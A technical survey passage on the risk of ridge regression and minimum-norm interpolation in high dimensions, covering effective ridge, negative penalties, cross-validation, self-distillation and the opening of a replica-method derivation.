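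Bach also shows that κ is the limit of 1/Tr[(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹], so we can estimate κ from the training inputs alone, without knowing Σ. The usual degrees of freedom of a ridge fit, Tr Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹, are also close to df1(κ), the same quantity computed with the true covariance Σ and penalty κ.

The effective ridge κ always lies between λ and λ + Tr(Σ)/n. When λ is large, κ is close to the upper bound, and the relative difference between κ and λ is small. The difference matters most when λ is small and p exceeds n.

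### Why interpolation carries its own penalty

As κ rises from zero, df1(κ) falls from p towards zero. If λ is zero or positive, the equation for κ requires df1(κ) ≤ n. For p < n that is always true, and κ goes to zero with λ, roughly as λ/(1 − γ). For p > n, however, df1 would exceed n if κ were too small. As λ falls to zero, κ stops at the positive value κ(0) for which

df1(κ(0)) = n.

This is because an exact fit to n samples uses n degrees of freedom, and spreading them over p > n directions recovers each coefficient only in part. With Σ = I, κ(0) = γ − 1, and the fit recovers a fraction 1/(1 + κ(0)) = n/p of β on average, the same fraction that the rotation argument gave for uncorrelated features.

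Features with small variance can act like an explicit penalty. Suppose n = 100 and there are 20 features with variance 1 and 10,000 features with variance 0.0001. The minimum-norm solution is Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, and the ridge solution is Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y. In XXᵀ/n, the weak features add about 0.01 to each diagonal entry and very little to the off-diagonal entries. This is almost the same as adding a penalty of λ = 0.01 to a regression on the 20 strong features. The effective ridge is 0.0124 for the minimum-norm solution and 0.0125 for the ridge regression on the strong features.

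### The general bias and variance

The correction factor for the bias comes from a short calculation. Replace A by A + tΣ, where t is a small number. The leave-one-out argument works as before and gives

(A + tΣ)⁻¹ ≃ ((a + t)Σ + λI)⁻¹,

where a = 1/(1 + q) now depends on t. Differentiating at t = 0 turns the left side into −A⁻¹ΣA⁻¹, and the bias is λ²βᵀA⁻¹ΣA⁻¹β. The right side becomes −(1 + a′)(κ/λ)²(Σ + κI)⁻¹Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹, since a = λ/κ at t = 0.

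To find a′, we differentiate q = Tr(Σ(A + tΣ)⁻¹)/n in the same way, which gives q′ = −(1 + a′)(κ/λ)²df2/n, where df2 = Tr Σ²(Σ + κI)⁻² is the sum of sⱼ²/(sⱼ + κ)². Substituting this into a′ = −a²q′ gives a′ = (1 + a′)df2/n, so 1 + a′ = 1/(1 − df2/n).

The variance is easier. Because Σ̂A⁻² is the derivative of λA⁻¹ with respect to λ, the variance (σ²/n)Tr(ΣΣ̂A⁻²) is σ² times the derivative of λq. But λq = κ − λ, so the variance is σ²(dκ/dλ − 1). Differentiating the equation for κ gives dλ/dκ = 1 − df2/n. The general formulas are therefore

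bias κ²βᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻²β / (1 − df2/n) and variance σ²df2/(n − df2).

The minimum-norm interpolator corresponds to κ = κ(0). With Σ = I, κ = γ − 1 and df2/n = 1/γ, so the formulas reduce to r²(1 − 1/γ) and σ²/(γ − 1), as before. For p < n and λ = 0, κ is zero and df2 is p, so the formulas give the least-squares risk σ²p/(n − p).

Both the bias and the variance contain the factor 1/(1 − df2/n), which equals dκ/dλ, the rate at which the effective ridge changes with the penalty. At λ = 0, this factor is infinite when p = n, whatever the eigenvalues of Σ, so correlation does not move the peak of the minimum-norm risk. When p > n, each term sⱼ²/(sⱼ + κ)² in df2 is smaller than the corresponding term sⱼ/(sⱼ + κ) in df1, so df2 is smaller than df1 = n and the factor is finite.

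Bach proves these formulas for features built from independent sub-Gaussian entries, meaning their extreme values are about as rare as a Gaussian's. Cheng and Montanari also allow the entries of zᵢ to be dependent, provided that convex functions of zᵢ stay close to their means. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues, 2026) derives the same ridge formula from a theory of general convex losses. It also covers features that are not linear mixtures of independent entries, such as smooth nonlinear transformations of Gaussian vectors. The theory depends on a comparison principle stated as a conjecture, so Cheng and Montanari's proof, which assumes a similar concentration condition, is the firmer result for ridge regression.

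### The same risk in a simpler problem

Textbook analyses of ridge regression often hold the inputs fixed and measure the error at those same inputs. The bias is then λ²βᵀΣ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻²β and the variance is (σ²/n)Tr Σ̂²(Σ̂ + λI)⁻². Replacing Σ̂ with Σ and λ with κ, then dividing both terms by 1 − df2/n, gives the risk on new inputs. The division can change the result a great deal for an interpolator, but Bach notes that at the best penalty df2 is usually much smaller than n, so the division often changes little.

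Cheng and Montanari interpret the division as extra noise. They describe an equivalent sequence model, with a single noisy measurement for each eigenvector of Σ:

yⱼ = √sⱼ βⱼ + (ω/√n)gⱼ.

Here βⱼ is the coefficient along vⱼ and the gⱼ are independent standard normal variables. Ridge regression with penalty κ estimates βⱼ by √sⱼ yⱼ/(sⱼ + κ), and its risk is

R = κ²βᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻²β + ω²df2/n.

The correct noise level is ω² = σ² + R, which includes the risk R itself. Substituting this and solving for R gives exactly the sum of the general bias and variance. Setting ω² = σ² would instead give the fixed-input result with Σ and κ.

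The leave-one-out argument makes this choice of noise plausible. The ridge solution satisfies λβ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ̂), and each training residual is λ/κ times eᵢ, the error on sample i when the model is fit without it. Therefore κβ̂ ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢeᵢ. Each sample affects the fit through its held-out error, whose mean square is σ² + R, so an error in one coefficient acts as noise in the estimates of the others.

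Cheng and Montanari warn against justifying the sequence model simply by multiplying the labels by Σ^(−1/2)Xᵀ/n. This also produces Σ^{1/2}β plus an error term, but it isn't clear why that error should have the same variance in all directions, and its size does not depend on λ, whereas ω depends on λ. The multiplication also doesn't explain why ridge regression on the original data should behave like ridge regression with penalty κ in the sequence model.

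### A worked example with two eigenvalues

Take n = 200 and p = 400, so γ = 2. Half the eigenvalues of Σ are 4 and the other half are 1/4. For the minimum-norm interpolator, κ must satisfy

4/(4 + κ) + (1/4)/(1/4 + κ) = 1,

and the solution is κ = 1. (Bach gives a closed formula for κ that covers any covariance with two distinct eigenvalues.) If all the eigenvalues were equal to their average of 2.125, κ would be 2.125, the largest value possible for a given average at this γ.

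| | Directions with variance 4 | Directions with variance 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average fraction of each coefficient recovered | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Contribution to df1/n | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Contribution to df2/n | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Bias if the whole signal lies here, before the correction | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Bias after dividing by 1 − df2/n | 0.125 | 2.0 |

The last two rows assume a signal variance βᵀΣβ of 1, so the null risk is also 1. In total, df2/n is 0.68, so the variance is 0.68/0.32 = 2.125 times σ², compared with σ² for Σ = I and the same n and p. Most of the increase comes from the large directions, where the fit is only weakly shrunk and follows the noise closely.

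If the signal lies in the large directions, the interpolator recovers most of it and the bias is 0.125. If it lies in the small ones, the bias is 2.0, twice the error of always predicting zero, even when the labels contain no noise. In the sequence model, the fit misses 80% of each coefficient in the small directions, leaving an error of 0.64. The missed signal still affects the labels, and because the interpolator has to fit them exactly, it uses the large directions to fit part of that signal. This adds 0.68 × 2.0 = 1.36 to the error.

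A ridge penalty reduces this second error. With λ = 4/9, κ rises to 2 and the bias for a signal in the small directions falls to 1.45. The bias for a signal in the large directions rises from 0.125 to 0.20, but the variance falls from 2.125σ² to 0.84σ². The small directions are so hard to learn here that, when the signal lies in them and there is no noise, ridge regression gives a lower risk than predicting zero only if λ is above about 20, and then by less than half a percent.

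### Coefficients with no preferred direction

Dobriban and Wager avoided the question of direction by taking β to be random, with mean zero and variance r²/p in every direction. The bias of the minimum-norm interpolator then simplifies to r²κ(0)/γ. The best penalty is again λ* = σ²γ/r² for every Σ, and with it the total risk simplifies to

σ²df1/(n − df1) = σ²(κ/λ* − 1).

In the two-eigenvalue example with σ² = 1 and r² = 4.5, λ* is 4/9 and κ is 2, so the tuned risk is 3.5. The minimum-norm interpolator has a risk of 4.375, and the null risk is about 9.56.

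Dobriban and Wager also found an inverse relation between the prediction error and the error in the coefficients themselves. Let P = R + σ² be the expected squared error on a new label at the best penalty. The expected squared distance between β̂ and β is then

r²(1 − 1/γ) + r²σ²/(γP).

For given r², σ² and γ, a covariance that makes prediction easier must therefore make estimation harder. Strongly correlated features confine the inputs to a few main directions, which are easy to learn, but the data then contain little information about the remaining coefficients. At γ = 1, the product of the two errors equals r²σ² for every Σ. In the example with r² = 4.5, the squared estimation error is 2.75 and the prediction risk is 3.5. With Σ = I, both would be 2.84.

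### When β is aligned with Σ

Averaging over all directions hides the contrast between the biases of 0.125 and 2.0 in the example. For random β with signal variance 1, the interpolator's bias is 0.235, which is fairly close to the lower value because 94% of the signal variance falls in the large directions. The first version of the paper by Hastie and colleagues covered only random β of this kind.

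The two 2020 extensions to aligned coefficients relaxed this assumption in different ways. According to Hastie and colleagues, Richards, Mourtada and Rosasco kept β random but gave it the covariance r²Φ(Σ)/p, for a chosen function Φ of the eigenvalues. An increasing Φ puts more of β in the high-variance directions. Choosing Φ(s) = 1/s spreads the signal variance equally over all directions and gives a bias of 1.06 in the example. Wu and Xu instead assumed that the pairs of eigenvalues and corresponding squared components of β have a limiting joint distribution.

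Hastie and colleagues later used weaker assumptions. In the general formula, the bias depends only on κ, df2 and the total squared length of β at each eigenvalue. They therefore only need the histogram of the eigenvalues to converge, along with the same histogram with each eigenvalue weighted by the squared component (vⱼᵀβ)². Their error bound at finite n and p does not require either histogram to converge.

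The formula λ* = σ²γ/r² for the best penalty holds when β has no preferred direction. For aligned coefficients, the best penalty can be quite different.

### Converting between the papers

The four main derivations use different symbols for the same quantities.

| Quantity | Dobriban and Wager | Hastie and colleagues | Bach | Cheng and Montanari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True coefficients β | w | β | θ* | β |
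| Number of features p | p | p | d | d |
| Noise variance σ² | 1 | σ² | σ² | τ² |
| Effective ridge κ, for λ > 0 | 1/v(−λ) | λ/(1 − γ + γλm(−λ)) | κ(λ) | λ⋆ |
| κ(0), for p > n | 1/v(0) | 1/(c₀γ) | κ(0) | λ⋆(0) |
| df1 and df2 | expressed through v and its derivative | integrals over the eigenvalue distribution | df₁ and df₂ | traces written out in full |

The function v is the Stieltjes transform of XXᵀ/n, the n × n counterpart of Σ̂. The signal strength α² in Dobriban and Wager's formulas is the SNR, because their noise variance is 1. Hastie and colleagues instead use κ for the share of the signal that the observed features capture, and Cheng and Montanari use it for the smaller of λ/λ⋆ and 1 − λ/λ⋆.

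Two misprints in the December 2020 preprint by Hastie and colleagues affect the variance of the minimum-norm interpolator. The variance formula lacks a factor c₀, and the text gives c₀ = γ(γ − 1) for Σ = I, which is the inverse of the correct value. For example, when Σ = I and γ = 2, the variance should be σ²/(γ − 1) = σ², but the printed formula gives 2σ². Multiplying by the correct c₀ = 1/(γ(γ − 1)) = 1/2 gives σ², while multiplying by the printed value of 2 gives 4σ².

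## When the best model has more parameters than data, or no penalty at all

With uncorrelated features, the lowest risk always occurred with fewer parameters than samples, and the best ridge penalty was positive whenever the labels contained noise. Both results can fail, depending on how the signal is distributed across the features.

The first result comes from how the model grows. The least-squares risk falls to zero as γ does, and it is always positive beyond the threshold. But this comparison gives small models an unrealistic advantage, because the length of β doesn't depend on the number of features. A model with ten features contains the whole signal and has only ten coefficients to estimate, whereas in practice a small model usually leaves out part of what determines the label.

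### Features that miss part of the signal

Hastie and colleagues study this case with a label that depends on two groups of features,

y = xᵀβ + wᵀθ + ε,

where the analyst observes x but not w. All the features are independent with variance 1. Let r² = ‖β‖² + ‖θ‖² be the total signal and h = ‖θ‖²/r² the hidden share.

Since w is independent of x, the analyst can't tell wᵀθ apart from label noise. The fit therefore behaves as in the earlier model, with signal (1 − h)r² and noise variance σ² + hr². The prediction also misses wᵀθ at the new point, which adds hr² to the error. If the risk includes this missing part, its limit is

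- hr² + (hr² + σ²)γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1;
- hr² + (1 − h)r²(1 − 1/γ) + (hr² + σ²)/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

Suppose the hidden share is h = 1/(1 + γ), which falls as the model grows. For r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the formula gives these values.

| γ | Hidden signal | Bias | Variance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.33 | 0 | 4.33 | 7.67 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 6.00 |
| 5.3 | 0.79 | 3.41 | 0.42 | 4.62 |
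| 20 | 0.24 | 4.52 | 0.07 | 4.83 |

Below the threshold, the risk starts at the null risk of 5 and only rises. Above it, the risk falls below 5 at γ = 2.75 and reaches its global minimum of about 4.62 near γ = 5.3. The best model thus has about five times as many parameters as samples, although its risk is only 8% lower than that of always predicting zero.

The location of the minimum depends on how quickly the features capture the signal. Hastie and colleagues show that when the hidden share is (1 + γ)^(−a), least squares below the threshold can beat the null risk only if a > 1 + 1/SNR, which is 1.2 here. With a = 2, the lowest risk is 4.59 below the threshold and 4.09 above it, near γ = 2.8. With a = 5, a small model captures most of the signal, and the lowest risk overall is about 2.2, at γ ≈ 0.4.

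In the power-law example of Hastie and colleagues, the deeper second descent comes entirely from the variance. They attribute it partly to extra features reducing the bias, but in this example extra features reduce the hidden signal and not its sum with the bias. That sum is r²[1 − (1 − h)/γ], which falls only if the observed share 1 − h grows faster than in proportion to γ, and under the power law the share always grows more slowly. Part of the variance is the hidden signal acting as noise, and this part shrinks quickly as the model grows.

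Tuning the penalty changes which model is best. In the example with a = 1, tuned ridge regression has its lowest risk, 4.16, near γ = 1.4. Hastie and colleagues find a minimum around γ = 1 for a = 2, and this minimum moves closer to 1 as the SNR grows. The best model size with a tuned penalty is therefore close to γ = 1, where the interpolator performs worst.

Parameter count may be a poor measure of these models' complexity. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, take the gap between a fit's error on new inputs and its training error, and define the fit's complexity as the number of features ordinary least squares would need to produce the same gap. In their misspecified example, with n = 100 and p up to 300, the best predictor lies beyond the threshold but has fairly low complexity by this measure.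 For uncorrelated features and pure-noise labels, the minimum-norm interpolator has a complexity of 0.59n at γ = 2 and 0.41n at γ = 10.

Principal component regression keeps only the highest-variance directions of the features, so it also leaves out signal, but the data-generating model stays the same. Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, derive its risk when the analyst knows Σ. The signal in the discarded directions again acts as extra noise, and the risk peaks when the number of retained directions equals n. If the coefficients tend to be larger in low-variance directions, the risk falls steadily as the number of retained directions grows past n.

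### Many noisy readings of a few hidden variables

In the misspecified model each new feature supplies a new piece of the signal. Real features often overlap instead, as when thousands of gene measurements reflect a few biological processes. Hastie and colleagues represent this with d hidden variables z, independent and standard normal, which determine both the label and the features:

y = θᵀz + ξ and xⱼ = wⱼᵀz + uⱼ.

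The noise uⱼ has variance 1, each wⱼ has length 1, and the wⱼ cover the d hidden directions evenly, so the feature covariance has d eigenvalues equal to 1 + p/d and p − d eigenvalues equal to 1. The coefficient vector β of the best linear predictor from x lies in the span of the eigenvectors with the larger eigenvalue. Because x doesn't determine z exactly, this predictor has an error of ‖θ‖²/(1 + p/d) plus the variance of ξ, even with unlimited data.

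With d = 20, n = 400, ‖θ‖ = 1 and no label noise ξ, the general risk formula gives these values for the minimum-norm solution.

| Features p | Error of the best linear predictor | Bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.091 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.182 |
| 440 | 0.043 | 0.0002 | 0.437 | 0.481 |
| 800 | 0.024 | 0.0012 | 0.0255 | 0.051 |
| 4,000 | 0.0050 | 0.0023 | 0.0008 | 0.0081 |
| 20,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 | 0.0036 |

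The excess risk is the sum of the bias and the variance. It falls steadily beyond the threshold, from 0.027 at p = 800 to 0.0026 at p = 20,000, and Hastie and colleagues find that it is lowest as γ tends to infinity. Their simulations, averaged over 100 data sets with d = 20, agree with the formula. Each extra feature is another noisy measurement of the same 20 variables, so the errors average out.

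They also vary the penalty, with n/d = 20. A large enough penalty removes the peak, and so does choosing the best penalty at each γ. For every penalty they try, the risk is lowest at large γ. When γ is large, the best penalty tends to zero, even with label noise of standard deviation 0.1.

This happens because the reading errors already act as a penalty. For p far above n, XXᵀ is close to (p/d)ZZᵀ + pI, where the rows of Z are the hidden variables of the training samples. Dividing by p/d shows that the minimum-norm solution behaves like ridge regression on z with penalty d/n, which is 0.05 here. Because the components of z are uncorrelated, the best penalty is (d/n)σ_ξ²/‖θ‖², where σ_ξ² is the variance of ξ. With σ_ξ = 0.1, this is 0.0005. The interpolator's implicit penalty is therefore already a hundred times too large, and a positive λ would increase it further. In the limit of many features,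 the interpolator's risk is 0.0031, compared with 0.0005 for the best ridge regression on z. A positive λ helps only when the label noise has a larger variance than the signal.

### Negative penalties

The same argument works for any Σ. Once Σ, β and σ² are given, the risk depends on λ only through the effective ridge κ, and for p > n the interpolator has a positive effective ridge κ(0). Since κ increases with λ, the best λ is positive if the risk is lowest at a κ above κ(0) and negative if it is lowest at a κ below κ(0).

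For p > n, the formula β̂_λ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y still defines an estimator when λ is negative, as long as −λ is below the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ/n. The estimator no longer minimises the penalised loss, which falls without limit in directions the data don't cover. Its coefficients are larger than those of the minimum-norm solution, and of the directions the data do cover, the increase is greatest where the data vary least.

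If the whole signal, with variance 1, lies in the large-eigenvalue directions of the earlier example (n = 200, p = 400, eigenvalues 4 and 1/4), the interpolator has κ(0) = 1 and a bias of 0.125. Without label noise, the best penalty is λ ≈ −0.09, which gives κ ≈ 0.66 and lowers the bias to 0.107. Label noise favours more shrinkage, so the best penalty rises to zero at σ² = 0.024 and is positive above that. A negative penalty therefore helps in this example only when the signal variance is more than 40 times the noise variance, and even then the gain is modest.

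Wu and Xu prove when this happens in general, provided the eigenvalues are bounded above and away from zero. The sign of the best penalty depends on how the average squared coefficient changes with the eigenvalue sⱼ.

- If it increases with sⱼ and there is no label noise, the best λ is negative.
- If it decreases with sⱼ, the best λ is positive even without label noise.
- If it doesn't change with sⱼ, the best λ is σ²γ/r², as for coefficients with no preferred direction.

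The variance always falls as λ rises, so enough noise makes the best penalty positive in every case. With more features, κ(0) is larger, so it takes more noise to make the best penalty positive. For p < n, κ(0) is zero, and Wu and Xu show that the best penalty is never negative.

Wu and Xu also consider penalties that weight directions differently. The best weights are inversely proportional to the expected squared coefficients. Rescaling the features to match these weights leaves the coefficients with no preferred direction, so the best λ can no longer be negative. In this sense, a negative λ partly compensates for a penalty with the wrong weights. Analysts rarely know enough about β to compute the best weights, but Wu and Xu find that weights based on certain powers of Σ can do better than equal weights.

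*On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) shows that when the extra features carry no signal, the best penalty to add equals the best one for the useful features alone minus the effective penalty from the noise features. In the earlier example of n = 100 samples with 20 features of variance 1 and 10,000 of variance 0.0001, the weak features together act like a penalty of 0.01. If only the 20 strong features carry signal, with r² = 5 and σ² = 1, their best penalty is 0.04, so the analyst should add 0.03. If σ² is instead 0.1, their best penalty is 0.004, so the analyst should add −0.006.

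### Evidence from real data

The theory followed an observation on real data. In *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*, Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020) predicted ten clinical measurements in 64 rats from the activity of 3116 liver genes. With 50 randomly chosen genes, cross-validation selected a clearly positive penalty. With all 3116, the smallest penalty they tried gave the lowest error for five of the ten measurements. For four others, a moderate penalty was best, but a penalty near zero did almost as well. They reported the same effect in several other genomic data sets.

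They reproduced it in a simulation with n = 64 in which every pair of features has covariance 0.1 and all coefficients are equal, so β points along the direction of highest variance. The signal has ten times the variance of the noise. The best penalty turned negative at about p = 600. At p = 1000 it was −150 on their scale, or about −2.3 when divided by n. The general formula is accurate here even though n is only 64. It predicts −2.4, with κ falling from 14.8 at λ = 0 to 12.2 at the best penalty.

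Their third experiment used images of handwritten digits, with the digit's value as the label, 64 training images and 2000 randomly chosen Fourier features. Averaged over 80 of the 100 training sets, the risk was lowest at a penalty of about −1.25 after division by n. In the other 20, XXᵀ had a small eigenvalue, and the risk became infinite at a less negative λ. Over all 100 sets, the average risk fell only until the penalty reached about −0.55. In practice, a negative penalty that helps on most training sets can greatly increase the risk on one with a small eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues can come arbitrarily close to zero, the expected risk may be infinite for every negative λ.

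Kobak and colleagues also proved that the implicit penalty can be set by adding columns of random numbers to the data. With q added columns of variance nλ/q, the minimum-norm solution approaches the ridge solution with penalty λ as q grows. In a simulation with n = 64 and p = 50, adding about 200 random columns brought the risk very close to that of the best ridge fit. When the columns had variance 1 instead, the risk was lowest at a certain number of columns, and beyond that number the best additional ridge penalty was negative.

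### A single strong direction

The examples so far suggest that a signal aligned with the high-variance directions is good for interpolation. Li and Sonthalia (2026), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, examine this for a covariance with a single large eigenvalue, Σ = I + ℓuuᵀ, where u is a unit vector and ℓ is the strength of the "spike". One eigenvalue doesn't change κ(0) in the limit, so κ(0) = γ − 1 as for uncorrelated features. For β of length 1, the general formula then gives the bias of the minimum-norm interpolator as

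- 1 − 1/γ if β is perpendicular to u;
- γ(γ − 1)(1 + ℓ)/(γ + ℓ)² if β points along u.

The variance is σ²/(γ − 1) in both cases. Comparing the two biases gives Li and Sonthalia's condition that alignment lowers the risk only if ℓ > γ(γ − 2). Here is the aligned case at γ = 10.

| Spike strength ℓ | Null risk | Bias | Bias as a share of null risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 90% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.49 | 74% |
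| 10 | 11 | 2.48 | 23% |
| 80 | 81 | 0.90 | 1.1% |
| 1000 | 1001 | 0.09 | 0.01% |

Li and Sonthalia then let γ grow without limit, and call overfitting benign if the interpolator's risk tends to zero, tempered if it tends to a positive number, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity. For β along u, overfitting is tempered if ℓ is fixed, catastrophic if ℓ grows with γ but more slowly than γ², tempered again if ℓ grows in proportion to γ², and benign if ℓ grows faster than γ². For β perpendicular to u, overfitting is always tempered.

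A stronger spike makes the signal easier to find, but the risk first rises catastrophically because Li and Sonthalia hold the length of β fixed. A stronger spike therefore also increases the variance of the signal, and the null risk rises to 1 + ℓ (last column of the table). The interpolator recovers a growing fraction of this signal, but for moderate ℓ the signal grows faster than the unrecovered fraction shrinks. When ℓ = γ, for example, the aligned risk tends to infinity, yet it is only about a quarter of the null risk. Relative to the null risk, alignment reduces the bias at every ℓ > 0, so "catastrophic" here does not mean that the interpolator is worse than predicting zero.

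Misspecification is a more serious obstacle. Li and Sonthalia let the label depend on the spike part of the input with weight α_Z and on the rest with weight α_A, so no single linear function of the features is exactly right. Overfitting is then never benign if the training and test data follow the same rule. For ℓ = p and β along u, their formula gives a risk of (α_Z − α_A)²/(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1). With α_A = 1 and α_Z = 1.1, the risk levels off at 0.01 as the number of features grows. The first term is also infinite at γ = 1, so misspecification produces double descent even without label noise.

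### Choosing the penalty from the data

An analyst who knows neither β nor σ² cannot tell from theory whether the best penalty is positive, zero or negative. Leave-one-out cross-validation can estimate the risk at each λ. The usual shortcut for computing it divides each training residual by 1 − xᵢᵀ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹xᵢ/n, but this fails for an interpolator because the residual and the divisor are both zero.

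Hastie and colleagues fix this by rewriting the ratio. With K = XXᵀ + nλI, the residual of sample i is nλ(K⁻¹y)ᵢ and the divisor is nλ(K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ. The factor nλ cancels, so the held-out error is

(K⁻¹y)ᵢ/(K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ,

which makes sense at λ = 0 and also for negative λ as long as K stays positive definite. For example, take the inputs (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 1) with labels 5 and 3. At λ = 0 the formula gives held-out errors of 3.5 and 2. A direct check agrees: the shortest fit to the second sample alone is (1.5, 0, 1.5), which predicts 1.5 for the first input instead of 5. One matrix inversion thus replaces n separate fits.

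Generalised cross-validation replaces each (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ with the average over all samples, which is close to 1/(nκ). Like leave-one-out tuning, it reaches the risk of the best penalty in the setting of Hastie and colleagues, where the features are uncorrelated and the coefficients have no preferred direction. Their proof assumes the search is over a fixed interval of positive penalties that contains the best one, so it does not cover cases where the best λ is zero or negative. *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (2026) studies misspecified models in high dimensions.

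Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, avoid the search over λ. They minimise the error at the training inputs instead of at new ones, which leads to the condition

λ = (σ²/n)/(weighted average of the squared coefficients along the eigenvectors of Σ̂),

with weights ŝ²/(ŝ + λ)³. Since the weights contain λ, they start from a guess and apply the equation repeatedly. They prove that this converges when the noise is small enough. In practice they estimate β and σ² from one preliminary ridge fit, or two when p > n, and in their simulations the resulting risk on new inputs was near the optimum over a wide range of settings. However, the right-hand side is always positive. At the training inputs an interpolator has no bias, so their criterion can't detect that it shrinks the coefficients too much, and the method never selects a zero or negative penalty when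 there is noise.

### Refitting on a model's own predictions

Self-distillation can reduce the risk of a model fitted with a badly chosen penalty, with little extra computation. It uses a fitted model, the "teacher", to train a "student" of the same kind on a mixture of the original labels and the teacher's predictions for the same inputs. For ridge regression, the student's labels are (1 − ξ)y + ξŷ, where ŷ is the vector of the teacher's predictions and ξ is a mixing weight. In *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) allow ξ to be any real number and prove that, with the best ξ, the student has a strictly lower risk than the teacher at every λ > 0 where the slope R′(λ) of the teacher's risk is not zero. The result holds for each individual training set, without assumptions about how the data arose.

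The reason is easy to see from the eigenvectors of Σ̂. Along each one, the teacher multiplies the least-squares fit by f = ŝ/(ŝ + λ). A student trained only on the teacher's predictions multiplies it by f². The difference f² − f equals λ times the derivative of f with respect to λ, so the mixed student is

β̂_λ + ξλ · dβ̂_λ/dλ.

Self-distillation therefore moves the coefficients in a straight line along the tangent to the ridge path. A small positive ξ lowers the risk if the risk falls as λ increases, and a small negative ξ lowers it if the risk rises. The student's risk is a quadratic function of ξ, so the best ξ has the same sign as the small step that lowers the risk, which is opposite to the sign of R′(λ).

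For uncorrelated features with γ = 2, r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the best penalty is 0.4 and gives a risk of 3.11. A teacher with λ = 2, five times the best value, has a risk of 3.48. The best mixing weight for its student is about −1.5, so the student trains on 2.5y − 1.5ŷ and has a risk of 3.13. Self-distillation thus removes almost all the excess risk from the wrong penalty. It can't go below 3.11, because tuned ridge is the best spectral filter for uncorrelated features. For other problems, Dang and colleagues give a condition on the curvature of the risk under which the best student beats the best teacher.

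If the best λ is negative and the risk increases with λ for all λ > 0, the best ξ is negative for every teacher with λ > 0. Self-distillation does not improve the minimum-norm interpolator, because that model already predicts the training labels exactly.

Most earlier work restricted ξ to values between 0 and 1. On two public data sets, on blog posts and crime rates, and on image features from a pretrained neural network, Dang and colleagues found that the best ξ lay in that range only for a narrow band of penalties and could be strongly negative when the penalty was large. They estimate the best ξ from the training data by generalised cross-validation, without refitting the model for each candidate value, and prove that this estimate is consistent in the proportional limit.

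## The replica method: how statistical physics reaches the same formulas

The derivations so far start from the closed formula for the ridge estimator and replace the random matrix in it with a fixed one. The replica method doesn't need such a formula. It treats the coefficient vector as a physical system whose energy is the training loss, and computes its average properties. Several steps of the method lack a proof, but for ridge regression it gives the same effective ridge and risk.

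### A probability distribution over coefficient vectors

Suppose that the features and the noise are Gaussian, and let

L(b) = ½‖y − Xb‖² + ½nλ‖b‖².

This is n/2 times the ridge criterion, so β̂_λ minimises it. The Gibbs distribution gives each coefficient vector b the probability density exp(−L(b)/T)/Z, where T > 0 is the temperature and Z = ∫exp(−L(b)/T)db makes the total probability 1. In physics, this distribution describes a system with energy L. As T falls to zero, the distribution concentrates on the vector with the lowest energy, which is β̂_λ.

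Because L is quadratic, the Gibbs distribution is Gaussian, with mean β̂_λ and covariance (T/n)(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹. In *Exact results on high-dimensional linear regression via statistical physics*, Mozeika, Sheikh and colleagues (2021) use the temperature to treat several kinds of inference together. With L as defined here, T → 0 gives ridge regression and T = σ² gives the Bayesian posterior for a Gaussian prior on the coefficients.

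The goal is to compute the average of log Z over training sets. As T → 0, −T log Z tends to the minimum of L, and calculating its average also yields the risk. Taking the log of the average of Z would be easier but misleading, because Z varies so much between training sets that a few rare ones dominate its average. For example, if Z were 1 or 100 with equal probability, the average of log Z would be 2.30, but the log of the average would be 3.92.

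### Averaging over copies

The replica method avoids the logarithm with the identity

E log Z = lim (E Zᵏ − 1)/k as k → 0,

which holds because Zᵏ is close to 1 + k log Z for small k. In the example with Z equal to 1 or 100, the right-hand side is 49.5 at k = 1, 2.92 at k = 0.1 and 2.36 at k = 0.01.

When k is a whole number, Zᵏ is an integral over k copies b₁, …, b_k of the coefficient vector, all facing the same training data. These copies are the replicas. The average over the data can now go inside the integral. On a single sample, copy i has the residual

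eᵢ = ε − xᵀ(bᵢ − β).

For fixed copies, the k residuals are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariances Cᵢⱼ = σ² + Qᵢⱼ, where

Qᵢⱼ = (bᵢ − β)ᵀΣ(bⱼ − β).

The average of exp(−Σᵢeᵢ²/2T) over one sample is det(I + C/T)^(−1/2). The n samples are independent, so

E Zᵏ = ∫ exp[−(n/2) log det(I + C/T) − (nλ/2T) Σᵢ‖bᵢ‖²] db₁…db_k.

After the averaging, the data no longer appear. The copies, which were independent given the data, now interact, but only through the numbers Qᵢⱼ, called overlaps in physics.

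For ridge regression, two copies drawn from the Gibbs distribution for the same data each equal β̂_λ plus an independent fluctuation, so their overlap is on average the excess risk R. The overlap of a copy with itself is larger by Tq, where q = Tr(Σ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹)/n is the quantity from the leave-one-out argument.

*Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, 2021) gives the full calculation for general losses. The calculation tracks the overlaps between copies and the overlaps between a copy and the true coefficients. With squared loss, subtracting β from every copy combines the two.

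### Replica symmetry and the saddle point

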